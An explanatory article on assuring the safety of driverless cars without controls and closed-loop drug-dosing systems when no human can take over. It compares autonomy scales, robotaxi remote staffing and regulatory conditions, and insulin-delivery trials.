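# Driverless cars without controls and drug-dosing AI without clinicians: assuring safety when no human can take over

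## Levels of autonomy and what "no human backup" means

A driverless car without controls is a passenger vehicle with no steering wheel or pedals, so nobody on board can drive it. Its medical counterpart is a system that measures a patient, calculates a drug dose and changes the delivery without a clinician approving each change. Paid rides in cars without human controls began in 2026. Reuters' *Amazon’s Zoox to start paid robotaxi rides in Vegas next week* (2026) reported that Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, would start them in Las Vegas in the second week of August.

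Many automated machines in both fields rely partly on a person who can step in to keep them safe. That person is a human backup only if they are available, informed and able to take over in time to prevent harm. An anaesthetist who watches the monitor with a hand free for the syringe pump qualifies, but a nurse two floors away who receives an unexplained alarm may not. Without such a person, the system has to do whatever they would have done, and somebody has to show that it does.

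Engineers call that work assurance, which means producing justified confidence that a system is safe enough. Imperial College London, where a group develops dosing software, wants that confidence before clinical deployment and regulatory approval. The work usually produces a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use and setting. What the argument must cover depends heavily on what people still do while the system runs. Scales of autonomy describe how tasks are divided between people and the system.

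### One scale for cars and drug doses

*Levels of Autonomy and Safety Assurance for AI-based Clinical Decision Systems* (Festor, Habli and colleagues, 2021) puts cars and drug-dosing AI on a single scale of autonomy. Members of the group had built the AI Clinician, which suggests intravenous fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis (a severe infection with organ failure). The evidence in the AI Clinician's safety case varies with how much clinicians leave to the system.

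| Festor level | Who does what | Car | Drug dosing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | No AI | Driver has no assistance | Standard care |
| 1 | AI suggests, human decides | GPS suggests a direction | Clinicians can see the AI's recommendation |
| 2 | AI decides, under permanent human oversight | Car follows its lane on the motorway, driver keeps hands on the wheel | AI changes doses, doctors check continually |
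| 3 | AI decides, without continuous oversight but with human backup | Car asks the person behind the wheel for help when it cannot deal with a situation | AI changes doses and can alert staff when uncertainty is high |
| 4 | AI decides, with no human backup available | Car has no driving cockpit | AI changes the dose with no human backup |

At Festor level 3, a person no longer watches the system continuously. Unlike at the lower levels, the system must recognise states in which its output might be wrong and request human input. The person will respond more slowly because they are no longer watching, which is acceptable if the delay stays within a suitable range for the application. Festor and colleagues' medical examples include a mechanical ventilator that adapts to the patient while weaning them off breathing support.

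At Festor level 4, the system should handle every situation within its defined scope of use. Removing the human backup does not remove uncertainty. Some of it will be epistemic, meaning that it comes from missing knowledge or data and more data could reduce it. The software may still detect that uncertainty and trigger an alert, but a handover, the transfer of control between system and human, requires a person.

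Festor and colleagues also assign the final decision and the burden of responsibility to the human up to Festor level 2, and to the AI from Festor level 3. This is the weakest part of the scheme. Bitterman and colleagues proposed a similar medical scale in 2020, with five steps from data presentation to full automation. *When Doctors and AI Interact* criticises that scale because such algorithms depend on the many people who helped to define their instructions. It seems safer to take "the AI decides" to mean only that the AI acts at the moment of decision, and to settle blame separately.

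Dosing systems that work in much the same way can sit at different points on this scale, and a closed-loop system can still have a human backup. In closed-loop dosing, a device measures the patient, calculates a dose, delivers it and measures again. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standard *Medical electrical equipment* (2007) covers controllers of this type, which compare a measured body variable with a reference value and adjust their output to change or hold that variable. Operating-room prototypes use real-time recordings of brain activity to control the level of sedation. Festor and colleagues class them at Festor level 2, because the clinician specifies the amount of drug wanted in a part of the body, and an anaesthetist supervises throughout and may take over at any point.

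In 2021 the same authors called Festor level 4 unrealistic with the technology of the day, for both cars and dosing. Citing an earlier review by the cardiologist Eric Topol, they also doubted that it would ever be desirable in healthcare. Robotaxis in Las Vegas have made the first judgement look outdated for cars, but they have little bearing on whether level 4 is desirable in healthcare.

### The SAE levels

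The best-known scale for cars comes from the engineering standards body SAE International. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016, has six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). Understanding the upper levels requires a few definitions.

A system's operating domain is the set of conditions its makers designed it for (SAE calls this the "operational design domain"). For a car, this might be one military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. For a dosing system, it would include patient types, drugs and sensors. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* (Shujaat, 2026) applies the idea to dentistry and adds contraindications and a "reversibility window", the period in which a clinician can still undo what the system did. The reversibility window matters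 for drugs too, since nobody can take back an intravenous dose.

Fallback is the response, by a human or the system itself, when the system fails or leaves its operating domain. It often ends in a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. In one of SAE's examples, a car with a system failure switches on its hazard lights, moves to the shoulder, parks and summons help.

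At SAE level 3, the system does all the driving within its operating domain, but a person must be ready to take over. After a request to intervene, the system can keep driving for at least several seconds while the person does so. Some level 3 systems can also pull over by themselves when there is a clear shoulder, but they remain at level 3 because they cannot do this every time they need to.

At SAE level 4, the system performs the fallback and reaches a minimal risk condition by itself. For example, a car may alert the person in the driver's seat that the motorway is about to end, but if that person is asleep, the car brings itself to a minimal risk condition. SAE International does not count such an alert as a request to intervene, because safety does not depend on the person responding.

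SAE level 5 keeps the same arrangement but removes the limits on the operating domain. The system can drive on any road and in any conditions that a typically skilled human driver could reasonably manage in its region of the world. A flooded road or a white-out snowstorm can still force it to stop.

SAE levels 4 and 5 therefore differ in operating domain, regardless of whether the car has a steering wheel. A car without controls that serves only one city district is level 4. A car with a wheel and pedals could be level 5 if its owner could choose to drive or let the system drive on any trip.

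The two scales roughly correspond. GPS guidance, the car example for Festor level 1, is SAE level 0 because SAE International does not count information or warnings as driving automation. Festor level 2 covers SAE levels 1 and 2, Festor level 3 corresponds to SAE level 3, and Festor level 4 covers SAE levels 4 and 5.

Festor level 4 and SAE level 4 correspond less closely than they seem to. Festor level 4 means there is no human backup, whereas SAE level 4 means the system can perform its own fallback. Either can occur without the other. A dosing pump running in a room that nobody enters has no human backup, whether or not its designers gave it a safe way to stop. An SAE level 4 car may have a sober, licensed driver in the front seat who could take over but doesn't need to. Festor and colleagues do expect a Festor level 4 system to cope with everything in its scope, but that is a requirement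 on the design, and they define the level by the absence of a human backup.

Other medical scales use the same numbers for different things. On the scale in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, a robot at the fourth level selects the surgical plan, but a surgeon approves it and supervises. The surgeon may also receive a request to take over when the robot's uncertainty exceeds safe limits. That robot would be no higher than level 3 on the Festor scale.

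IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2017), a technical report on devices with some degree of autonomy, describes autonomy through four functions: monitoring, generating options, selecting one and executing it. This is useful for dosing because a pump might carry out every dose change while a nurse still selects each one, and a single number for autonomy would hide this division. The four functions don't cover who is present when something goes wrong, which is the focus of the Festor scale.

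### A lift, an empty seat and a sleeping patient

A passenger lift has no operator, and its riders can do little more than choose a floor. The SAE levels apply only to road vehicles, but airport shuttles on enclosed courses are similar to lifts, and SAE International says they have operated at SAE level 4 for many decades. By the same reasoning, the lift belongs at Festor level 4, if AI is defined broadly enough to include its controller. The alarm button does not change this. It reaches someone who can send a technician to free the passengers after the lift has stopped safely. This rescue is useful, but it isn't human backup, because the technician never controls the lift in motion.

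The SAE level of a car with a steering wheel but nobody in the driver's seat depends on who performs the fallback, which a bystander cannot see. The car is level 4 if the system can always perform the fallback itself. It is level 3 if the design relies on a person elsewhere to drive the car out of trouble, and since 2021 SAE International has allowed that classification even for a car with no controls. That person does remote driving, which means steering, braking or accelerating from a distance. Remote assistance means giving advice or confirmation to a car that continues to drive itself, such as confirming that an object in the lane is an empty bag. A car that uses only remote assistance can still be level 4.

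The insulin pump is harder to classify. Suppose a pump reads a glucose sensor, adjusts the insulin through the night and sounds an alarm when glucose falls too low. If the wearer is awake and has something sugary within reach, this is Festor level 3. If the wearer is asleep, the level depends on whether the alarm wakes them in time. They have longer to respond than a driver on a motorway, because glucose changes over minutes rather than a second or two. But the wearer is also the patient, and too much insulin can leave them confused or unconscious, so the error that requires them to step in can also prevent them from doing so. A parent in the next room with a second alarm would restore Festor level 3 without any change to the pump.

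SAE International treats the sleeper differently, because its levels follow the intent of the design. If a person improperly falls asleep in an SAE level 3 car, SAE still classifies them as the user who stands ready to take over, and the car remains at level 3. That is reasonable for a vocabulary, which would be useless if a car changed level whenever its occupant fell asleep, but it is a poor basis for a safety argument. A design that relies on a sleeping person has no human backup at that moment, whatever its level. A person who sleeps while wearing an insulin pump is not even misusing the device, since people have to sleep.

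### Why a level does not measure risk

Festor and colleagues grant that risk and autonomy are correlated, but they hold that a level of autonomy has meaning only relative to an environment and a task. They compare a lawn mower with a car, which could both have the same level. A mower that fails leaves an untidy lawn, while a car that fails to keep its lane on the motorway can kill people.

SAE level 4 is technically easier to reach for the airport shuttle on its fenced course than SAE level 3 is for a car on open roads, with mixed traffic and bad weather. Similarly, a system that adjusts a drug with a wide safe range at Festor level 4 might well endanger patients less than one that adjusts a drug with a narrow safe range at Festor level 2, particularly if the doctor supervising the level 2 system has four other patients.

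SAE International treats its levels as names rather than ranks, so SAE level 4 is not "better" than SAE level 2, and a feature that falls short of SAE level 4 because it sometimes needs a remote person is not unsafe for that reason. The manufacturer assigns the level to express what the design is meant to do, and SAE International holds that no practical set of tests could conclusively verify it. A company that labels its car SAE level 4 intends the car to reach a minimal risk condition whenever it needs to, with no human help. The label does not measure how often the car manages this or how many people get hurt when it doesn't.

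## The people behind a car with no steering wheel

A car with no steering wheel has no driver, but other people still advise it from a control room, collect it when it breaks down, ride in it, or have to move it out of the way of a fire engine. Whether any of them is a human backup depends on what they can see, what they can command the car to do, and how quickly the command takes effect.

### Advice from a distance

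In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven US companies that run driverless vehicles what their remote staff do. Most of that work is remote assistance. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compares the job at Aurora, a driverless-truck company, to that of a dispatcher who gives information to a human driver. Motional's reply to Markey describes a car that meets unusual traffic controls at a pick-up point, stops, and sends a remote agent a picture of the situation with a proposed plan. The agent approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get round a blocked area.

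Motional's agents see through the car's exterior cameras and sensors but cannot see into the cabin. Zoox's remote assistants, called tacticians, also see the software's next planned move. The car's software checks each suggestion against its sensor data and follows it only if the path appears clear. Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, has published a video of a car that holds back from a suggested path because a cyclist is about to enter it.

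In *Advice, not control* (2026), Waymo puts the median one-way transmission delay at about 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 for those abroad. The agent also has to look at the scene and enter an answer, so the whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds", according to Waymo's reply to Markey. In five seconds, a car at 45 miles per hour travels about 100 metres. Waymo therefore doesn't use remote assistance to avoid collisions, and the software keeps driving while it waits for an answer.

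### Remote driving

A remote driver works from the same kind of video, but every delay directly affects the car's movement. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car travels six metres at 45 miles per hour and a little over one metre at 10 miles per hour.

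This is probably why the companies that allow any direct control allow it only at very low speeds. Tesla told Markey that its staff may take control as a last resort. The car must be stationary or nearly so, its systems and connection must pass a check, and it cannot exceed 10 miles per hour. This lets staff move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it.

Waymo stresses that it has no remote drivers, but it has a tool for moving a car that has stopped in a lane beside the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained agent can prompt the car to move forward at 2 miles per hour, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training. It is hard to say why this counts as advice while Tesla's remote operation at 10 miles per hour counts as driving, except that the Waymo agent has fewer choices to make.

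### People at the scene

A field crew has the best view and the fullest control, but it has to travel to the car first. Zoox's *Law Enforcement Interaction Plan* (2025), a manual for police and firefighters, explains that the company's crews can switch off autonomous mode on site. If the car cannot move under its own power, it needs a tow truck. Even the crew cannot release the electronic parking brake, so someone has to put skates under all four wheels and winch the 2,650-kilogram car onto a flatbed.

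Passengers are already in the car, but they may not be watching the road. In a Zoox car, the two rows of seats face each other, so one row rides backwards. A stop button lets a passenger tell the car to stop, but not choose where. Tesla's *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* (2025) describes a cruder way to stop the company's Model Y robotaxis, which should park if a passenger unbuckles a seat belt or opens a door. Passengers of both companies can also talk to remote staff.

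All of this assumes that the passenger is awake. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) opens with a man who fell asleep on the way home from a party and woke to find Los Angeles firefighters opening the door. Zoox tells emergency workers to treat the people inside as riders and to contact the company instead. That seems right, since nobody has trained the passengers or checked that they are sober. A safety case cannot count on a passenger to prevent harm, though an alert one might well prevent some.

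Police and firefighters often know better than anyone where the car should go, but they have almost no way to direct it there. Only Zoox's own staff can switch off autonomous mode, so an officer has to phone the company or use the intercom on the door. If no crew is on hand, officers may shove the car aside with another vehicle's push bumper, which could damage its sensors.

Tesla's plan for the Model Y has an extra step before towing. An officer first phones the company and asks it to move the car remotely. If that fails, the officer holds a badge up to a camera in the door pillar, and Tesla can then grant access to the controls so that the officer can drive the car away. This step requires a steering wheel, so a car without one has to be towed if Tesla can't move it remotely.

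The US road safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), wrote to developers in July about "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with emergency work, including cars that drove into active scenes and blocked ambulances (NHTSA, 2026). The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, pointed out that emergency crews don't bring extra people to drive a stuck car away (Transport Topics, 2026).

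### What NHTSA required of Zoox

NHTSA reads federal safety standards as requiring controls that Zoox's cars lack, so the company needed an exemption. In August 2025, the agency let Zoox demonstrate the cars on public roads for a year, without charging fares, in parts of the San Francisco Bay Area and around Las Vegas (NHTSA, 2025). Several of the exemption's 28 conditions concern people. NHTSA redacted some limits on remote operations because Zoox had asked for confidentiality, so the public version may understate what the company had to do.

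Under the strictest condition in the public text, Zoox could run the cars only while a trained remote assistant was on duty, attentive at all times and ready to make each car stop, stay stopped or pull over. This assistant is the closest thing to a human backup.

It is less clear whether the assistants are informed. The public text sets no limit on the number of cars per assistant, and Zoox could run up to fifty cars from the start. Zoox told Markey in March 2026 that its assistants monitor the fleet but are not "in the loop" until the software asks for help. An assistant who waits for requests learns only of problems the software has noticed, so a car that doesn't detect heavy smoke won't ask for help with it. Carrier Management reported that Zoox recalled its 105 cars in July 2026 to update the software because they might not detect such smoke.

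The assistant also cannot always act in time. Zoox told Markey's office that the worst-case delay is 333 milliseconds, during which a car at 45 miles per hour, the highest speed limit on the permitted roads, travels about seven metres. The assistant's own reaction time adds to that delay. The condition therefore provides a human who could stop the car when trouble develops slowly, such as when it is heading for a closed street or carrying a sick passenger, provided somebody notices. That person could not prevent a sudden collision, such as with a child who runs out from between parked cars.

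NHTSA allowed remote driving only to recover a car, reposition it or carry out other short field operations. The car has usually stopped by then, so the remote driver is like the lift technician who frees the passengers. But a car stopped in a live traffic lane is less safe than a lift stopped between floors, because other vehicles can hit it and an ambulance may need the space. A remote driver can prevent harm by clearing the lane, but only if they start soon enough. The public text sets no deadline for starting, though it requires Zoox to notify NHTSA whenever a car has been stuck in a traffic lane for more than two minutes and cannot proceed without outside help.

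Zoox also had to have field crews available at all times to go to any car, with the means to take control and move it to a safe place. The public text of this condition has the same gap, because it sets no maximum arrival time. Someone half an hour away can recover the car but isn't a human backup in any useful sense.

Other conditions required Zoox to report events, which produces evidence but doesn't put anyone in a position to take over. Every month Zoox had to list each loss of connection to its operations centre that lasted longer than 15 seconds. A car going 45 miles per hour covers about 300 metres in 15 seconds, so it could travel that far while no remote assistant could tell it to stop, and Zoox would not have to report the lost connection.

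Zoox also had to list every unplanned input from a person to keep a trip going or to help with a situation the software couldn't handle. NHTSA counted even a simple confirmation from a remote assistant as an input. Because Zoox also had to report each car's monthly mileage, the agency could calculate how often Zoox's cars needed help per mile, a figure that all seven companies withheld from Markey.

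The letter expired on August 4, 2026. The commercial exemption that NHTSA granted a few days earlier still requires trained remote assistants to be available at all times, according to law firm Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*.

### Remote staffing in 2026

The replies to Markey, together with Waymo's own statement and NHTSA's letter, allow a rough comparison of three robotaxi companies.

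| | Waymo | Tesla | Zoox |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remote assistance | Staff answer requests from the car, from cabin checks to suggested paths | Staff answer requests from car or rider, and can change the route, nudge the car or reboot its systems | Staff monitor the fleet and answer requests from the car |
| Remote driving | None, apart from the 2 mph tool | Last resort, up to 10 mph | Recovery and short repositioning only, under NHTSA's 2025 letter |
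| Staff and cars | About 70 people on duty, 3,000 cars | No figures given | No staff figure; 105 cars in July 2026 |
| Location | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines | Austin and Palo Alto | More than one US centre |
| Delay | Median 150 ms one way from the US, 250 ms from abroad | No figures given | Worst case 333 ms |

Waymo's figures give about 43 cars for each person on duty. The company's reply lists its ratio of operators to vehicles as confidential, although it gives both numbers a few pages earlier. The number of cars on the road per person is lower at any moment, because some cars will be charging or parked. The agents work as a shared pool and are not assigned particular cars.

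Waymo's cars cannot be driving under anything like constant human guidance. With seventy agents on duty at all times, the agents work a total of 11,760 hours a week, and Waymo provides about 400,000 rides a week. Even if the agents did nothing but help the cars and never took a break, they would have less than two minutes for the average ride. The cars could still depend heavily on agents in a few places or at a few moments, and Waymo has not published the figures that would show whether they do.

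Markey's office emphasizes the differences in how long signals take to travel from car to agent, which ranged from about 100 milliseconds at May Mobility, a driverless shuttle company, to 300 at Motional. These differences would matter a lot for remote driving but probably much less for advice, because a person needs seconds to understand the scene. The missing figures on how often staff help seem a more serious gap.

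About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and hold Philippine driving licences. Waymo trains them on local US road rules and sends collisions and other complex events to a specialist team in the United States. Markey's office objects that a foreign licence doesn't show knowledge of US rules. Under its 2026 exemption, Zoox must keep all its remote operators in the United States.

No Chinese operator took part in the inquiry. Waymo said in its reply that some US and Chinese companies use teleoperation, but a competitor's remark is weak evidence. Waymo gave no figures and did not say how many cars each person handles at those companies or what happens when that person doesn't respond.

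### Does the fleet depend on its remote staff?

The companies respond that remote assistance cannot be a backup, because the car never stops driving itself and must be safe even if no one answers. Aurora has made this a formal safety requirement. If a specialist fails to respond to a truck's request, for whatever reason, the truck should carry out a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway. Zoox says its cars can reach a minimal risk condition without any connection. Waymo's software resolves the vast majority of its own requests before an agent answers. In 2025 Waymo had the certification firm TÜV SÜD audit its remote assistance, and the auditors confirmed that it followed industry best practice.

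That audit supports the claim that Waymo's agents advise the cars and don't drive them. It has less bearing on whether the fleet could operate without the agents. Markey's office argues that the fleet depends on them, because several companies' cars pull over when they lose their connection to staff.

A car that stops when its connection fails doesn't necessarily need remote staff. It may stop from caution when it could have gone on safely, and Motional stops its cars partly to keep track of where they are. Staff shortages provide better evidence that the cars need people. During a San Francisco blackout in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent so many requests for confirmation at dark traffic lights that answers came late and cars held up traffic. Zoox monitors how busy its assistants are and will take cars out of service if there aren't enough people. The number of people on shift limits how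 many cars can run, which would make little sense if the cars didn't need them.

Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* that remote staff exist for the times when the system doesn't respond as it should.

Remote agents can also give wrong answers. Every company assured Markey that its software would ignore dangerous advice, but the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, found that a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. The software can reject a suggested path because a cyclist is in the way, but it is much less able to reject a wrong answer to a question it couldn't resolve itself. In those cases the car does depend on the person, and requesting help can make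 it less safe than staying where it was.

Both sides are right about different harms. Nobody in a control room will prevent a crash that happens within a second, and the companies are right not to claim otherwise. But a car is "safe without an answer" only if it has stopped somewhere harmless. When a car with no steering wheel stops in front of an ambulance and cannot work out how to leave, the remote assistant may be the only person who can get it moving before the field crew arrives. Whether they do so in time depends partly on how many other cars are waiting for an answer.

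## Machines that set drug doses

Most automated insulin systems have no staff monitoring them remotely. A pump worn on the body delivers insulin day and night, and the patient is usually the one who has to notice a fault.

Insulin lowers the amount of glucose in the blood. People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin, and some people with type 2 diabetes, whose bodies respond poorly to it, need extra. Too little insulin damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over years, and a complete interruption can cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, within hours. Too much insulin makes glucose fall too low, and a person whose glucose is severely low needs someone else's help to recover.

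### How the loop works

A sensor just under the skin measures glucose every few minutes and sends each reading to software on a phone or in an insulin pump. The software predicts how glucose will change, calculates how much insulin would bring it to a target, and sets the pump to deliver that amount under the skin. It repeats the calculation with each new reading.

The prediction depends on how strongly the wearer responds to insulin. CamAPS FX, a phone app from the British company CamDiab, starts with the wearer's weight and usual total daily dose. According to *Closed-loop therapy*, the app then estimates how much a unit of insulin lowers that person's glucose and how long the insulin stays active, and keeps adjusting both estimates. Its default target is 104 mg/dL, but the user can choose another between 80 and 200. Roman Hovorka, the app's creator, explained in NIHR Cambridge BRC's *Artificial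 pancreas proves ‘life-changing’ for very young children with type 1 diabetes* (2022) that it also learns how a child's need for insulin changes over the day.

Insulin under the skin works slowly, so the software has to keep count of what it has already given. A much simplified version of the calculation is:

dose = (current glucose − target) ÷ sensitivity − insulin already active

Suppose a person's glucose is 200 mg/dL, the target is 100, and one unit of insulin lowers their glucose by 50. The first dose is 2 units. Five minutes later, the insulin has barely started to work and the sensor still reads about 200. If the software ignored the insulin still active from earlier doses, which engineers call "insulin on board", it would give another 2 units. After an hour of such readings it would have given 24 units, enough to kill. Instead, it subtracts the 2 units still active and gives nothing.

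Many real systems go further and use model predictive control. The software uses a mathematical model of the wearer's glucose and insulin to predict how glucose would change over the next few hours under different patterns of insulin delivery. It picks the best pattern but carries out only the first few minutes of it. Then it takes a new reading and repeats the process, which limits how long a wrong prediction can do harm.

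An insulin pump cannot remove insulin it has already delivered. If the person in the example has 2 units active and a glucose of 140 mg/dL, their glucose could still fall by up to 100 mg/dL after the pump stops, to a dangerous 40. To prevent this, the wearer has to eat or drink something sugary. The Inreda AP, a Dutch system, partly solves this problem by also delivering glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose.

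### With and without meal announcements

Meals are the hardest part of the day for the software to manage. Bread or rice can raise glucose faster than insulin delivered under the skin can lower it, so the insulin needs to be given before the meal. In a hybrid closed-loop system, the user enters the carbohydrates in a meal or orders a dose before eating, and the software handles the background insulin and the corrections.

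A fully closed-loop system receives no notice of meals, so it has to infer them from rises in glucose, deliver insulin quickly, and cut back just as quickly when the rise stops. OpenAPS, a free system that people with diabetes wrote for themselves, gives a series of small extra doses and reduces the background insulin to compensate, so that more of the insulin acts early. The software also has to avoid treating a false sensor reading as a meal and giving insulin that isn't needed.

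"Fully closed-loop" has no settled meaning. Lal, Braune and colleagues (2026) found in *Fully closed-loop systems* that some people use the term for any system that works without meal announcements, others only for systems that need no user input at all, and others only for systems that no human helps operate or oversee. According to MedTech Dive, the American pump maker Insulet defines the term to mean that nobody, including a clinician, should have to choose the initial settings or adjust them later.

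A group led by Brynn Marks of the charity Breakthrough T1D published a consensus definition for type 1 diabetes in October 2026. Isaacs (2026) reports in *Diabetes Dialogue* that the definition rules out mandatory announcements of meals or activity and grades systems by results. Class 3, the lowest grade, requires glucose to be between 70 and 140 mg/dL for more than 50% of the day, Class 2 for more than 70%, and Class 1 for more than 90%. In every class, time below 54 mg/dL must stay under 1%. Trials must also show that people with high distress or poor quality of life improve, and that those already doing well do not get worse. This requirement guards against trials that recruit only enthusiasts on low-carbohydrate diets.

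The grades help compare products, but they describe glucose control over a whole day, so a system could reach Class 1 and still depend on the wearer to deal with a blocked tube.

A user who doesn't have to announce meals still has to handle exercise, illness and broken equipment. Lal and colleagues point out that people find it harder to remember to announce sudden changes in their insulin needs that happen less often than meals. Even in their most automated category, which they describe as "set-and-forget" for a few days at a time, the user has to deal with occasional equipment failure. Automation takes over the frequent tasks first and leaves the user with the rare ones, which they get little practice at handling.

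### What the trials found

Trials usually measure time in range, the share of the day a person's glucose is between 70 and 180 mg/dL (3.9 to 10.0 mmol/L). One percentage point is about 14 minutes a day. Trials also report HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over the previous two or three months.

Hybrid systems have the strongest evidence. *A Randomized Trial of Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 2 Diabetes* (Kudva, Raghinaru and colleagues, 2025) assigned 319 adults to an automated system or their existing insulin treatment for 13 weeks, and gave everyone a glucose sensor. The share of time that blood glucose stayed in the target range rose from 48% to 64% in the automated group and from 51% to 52% in the comparison group. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, or more than three hours a day. One person in the automated group had a severe episode of low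 blood glucose. HCPLive (2025) reported that it was resolved with carbohydrates by mouth, which the pump could not have provided.

In *Tubeless automated insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in children and adults*, Wilmot, Beltrand and colleagues recruited 188 people aged 4 to 70 with type 1 diabetes and high HbA1c, all on daily injections, at 19 hospitals in Britain, Belgium and France. After 13 weeks, HbA1c had fallen from 8.1% to 7.2% with the automated system and from 8.1% to 8.0% with injections. No one in either group had severe low blood sugar or ketoacidosis. Insulet paid for the trial, but the difference in HbA1c is too large for the funding to be much of a concern.

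The CLOSE IT trial is the cleanest test of what people lose when they stop announcing meals, because both groups used the same open-source system. In *Glycemic Outcomes During Outpatient Use of Automated Insulin Delivery Without Meal Announcement*, Wilkinson, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2026) had adults with type 1 diabetes announce meals for 12 weeks, then randomised 73 of them to stop or continue for 12 more. At the end, time in range averaged 66% among those who stopped and 69% among those who continued. After adjustment, it was 2.2 percentage points lower in the group that stopped, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.2 points lower to 1.7 points higher. The loss is probably small, but the trial cannot exclude a reduction in time in range of about an hour and a half a day.

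Not announcing meals reduced time in range more in a first test of MiniMed Vivera, a newer commercial algorithm. Bellini (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, reports that 24 adults spent 82% of the time in range when they announced every meal, 74% when they announced none, and 77% when they announced as they pleased. These adults already had very good control, so their time in range had further to fall. *Glycaemic control and variability with different commercially available hybrid closed loop systems* pooled randomised trials of hybrid systems and found an average of 71% in adults. A system can therefore come close to the typical hybrid result without meal announcements.

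*Bihormonal fully closed-loop glucose control in adolescents with Type 1 diabetes* (Booijink, de Haan and colleagues, 2026) reports the first trial of the two-hormone Inreda AP in adolescents. The trial assigned 20 people aged 12 to 18 to two weeks on the system and two weeks on their usual treatment, in random order. Among the 15 with usable data, median time in range was 75% on the Inreda AP and 61% on usual treatment. There were no severe lows, but 15 people using the system for two weeks each adds up to about seven months of use, too little to say much about rare events. The comparison also relied on different glucose sensors in the two periods, because the sensor meant to measure both proved unreliable.

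*Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (Ali, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) combined ten randomised trials covering 786 people and found a gain of 22 percentage points in time in range. That average mixes different systems and patients, so the 14-point gain in the large trial by Kudva and colleagues seems a safer guide to the effect of a hybrid system.

Severe lows are rare enough that most of these trials saw one or none. An older trial of another system, the iLet, found 17.7 severe lows per 100 participant-years with the device and 10.8 with usual care, according to Drug Topics' *Improved Glycemic Control, Time in Target Range Found with iLet Bionic Pancreas*. That difference could easily be chance. At the device's rate, about one severe low for every six years of use, the 125 people on the automated system in the trial by Wilmot and colleagues would have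 had five or six in 13 weeks. They had none, which is mildly reassuring, although the people and the systems were different.

Some harm occurs while the loop is not running. In a Cambridge trial of a fully closed-loop system in 26 adults with type 2 diabetes on dialysis, the only episode of severe hypoglycemia happened while the algorithm was not operating, according to *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes*. From the patient's perspective, that event belongs in the algorithm's record, even if software engineers might want to leave it out, because patients have to live through the system's interruptions too.

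### What regulators have cleared

Europe has gone further than the United States. In January 2026, CamDiab announced European approval for CamAPS Liberty, a version that needs neither carbohydrate counting nor doses before meals (*Approval granted for the world’s first, commercially available, fully closed-loop algorithm*, 2026). Close Concerns' *mylife and CamDiab introduce CamAPS Liberty fully closed-loop feature within CamAPS FX* describes it as a more proactive form of the existing algorithm, for people with type 1 diabetes. Users switch it on in their existing app.

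The pump's seller, mylife Diabetes Care, scheduled the launch for 1 September in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, and for later that month in New Zealand and Australia. Almost 1,200 selected users had tried the feature since May. The company says they found it less of a mental burden, but feedback from selected early users is weak evidence about safety.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared several hybrid systems for type 2 diabetes as well as type 1. Close Concerns' *Tandem’s Control-IQ+ receives CE-Mark for T2D as well as T1D during pregnancy* dates the clearances of Omnipod 5 to August 2024, Control-IQ+ to February 2025 and MiniMed 780G to September 2025. A fourth system, twiist, followed in October 2026. Bellini reports that time in range rose from 57% to 73% over 13 weeks in twiist's main trial of 307 adults, with no severe lows.

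Insulet is planning an insulin-dosing system for type 2 diabetes that does not let the wearer order a dose. The company's chief medical officer, Trang Ly, told MedTech Dive that it has "no bolus button". Everyone begins on the same dose, and the algorithm adjusts it from there. In Insulet's study of 36 adults, some needed 10 units a day and others 150. Time in the target glucose range rose from 51% to 64%. Insulet began a randomised trial of up to 350 adults in 2026, and it plans to apply to the FDA in 2027 and start sales in 2028.

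An insulin pump without a dose button is the closest thing in medicine to a car without a steering wheel. Unlike the car's passenger, though, the pump's wearer has a fallback, which is to take the pump off and drink a glass of juice to raise their blood sugar. The juice helps only if the wearer is awake and able to swallow.

### Slower and faster dosing

Some software changes insulin doses without a pump. d-Nav, for example, uses a person's glucose measurements to revise their prescribed insulin dose between clinic visits, and the person injects it. This is still a feedback loop, but each cycle takes days. A wrong dose can do harm on the first evening, but the slower pace gives the person a chance to see the dose before each injection and refuse it, and a nurse who looks at the records a few days later can stop a bad trend.

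During surgery, blood pressure can fall within a minute, and an anaesthetist often corrects it by adjusting an infusion of noradrenaline, a drug that tightens blood vessels. In a 2021 randomised trial by Joosten and colleagues, a closed-loop controller adjusted the infusion for half of 30 patients having abdominal surgery, and staff adjusted it for the rest. Patients on the controller spent a median of 1.6% of the operation with blood pressure more than 10% below their normal level, compared with 15.4% for the others. A controller can make small corrections continually, while an anaesthetist also has other tasks.

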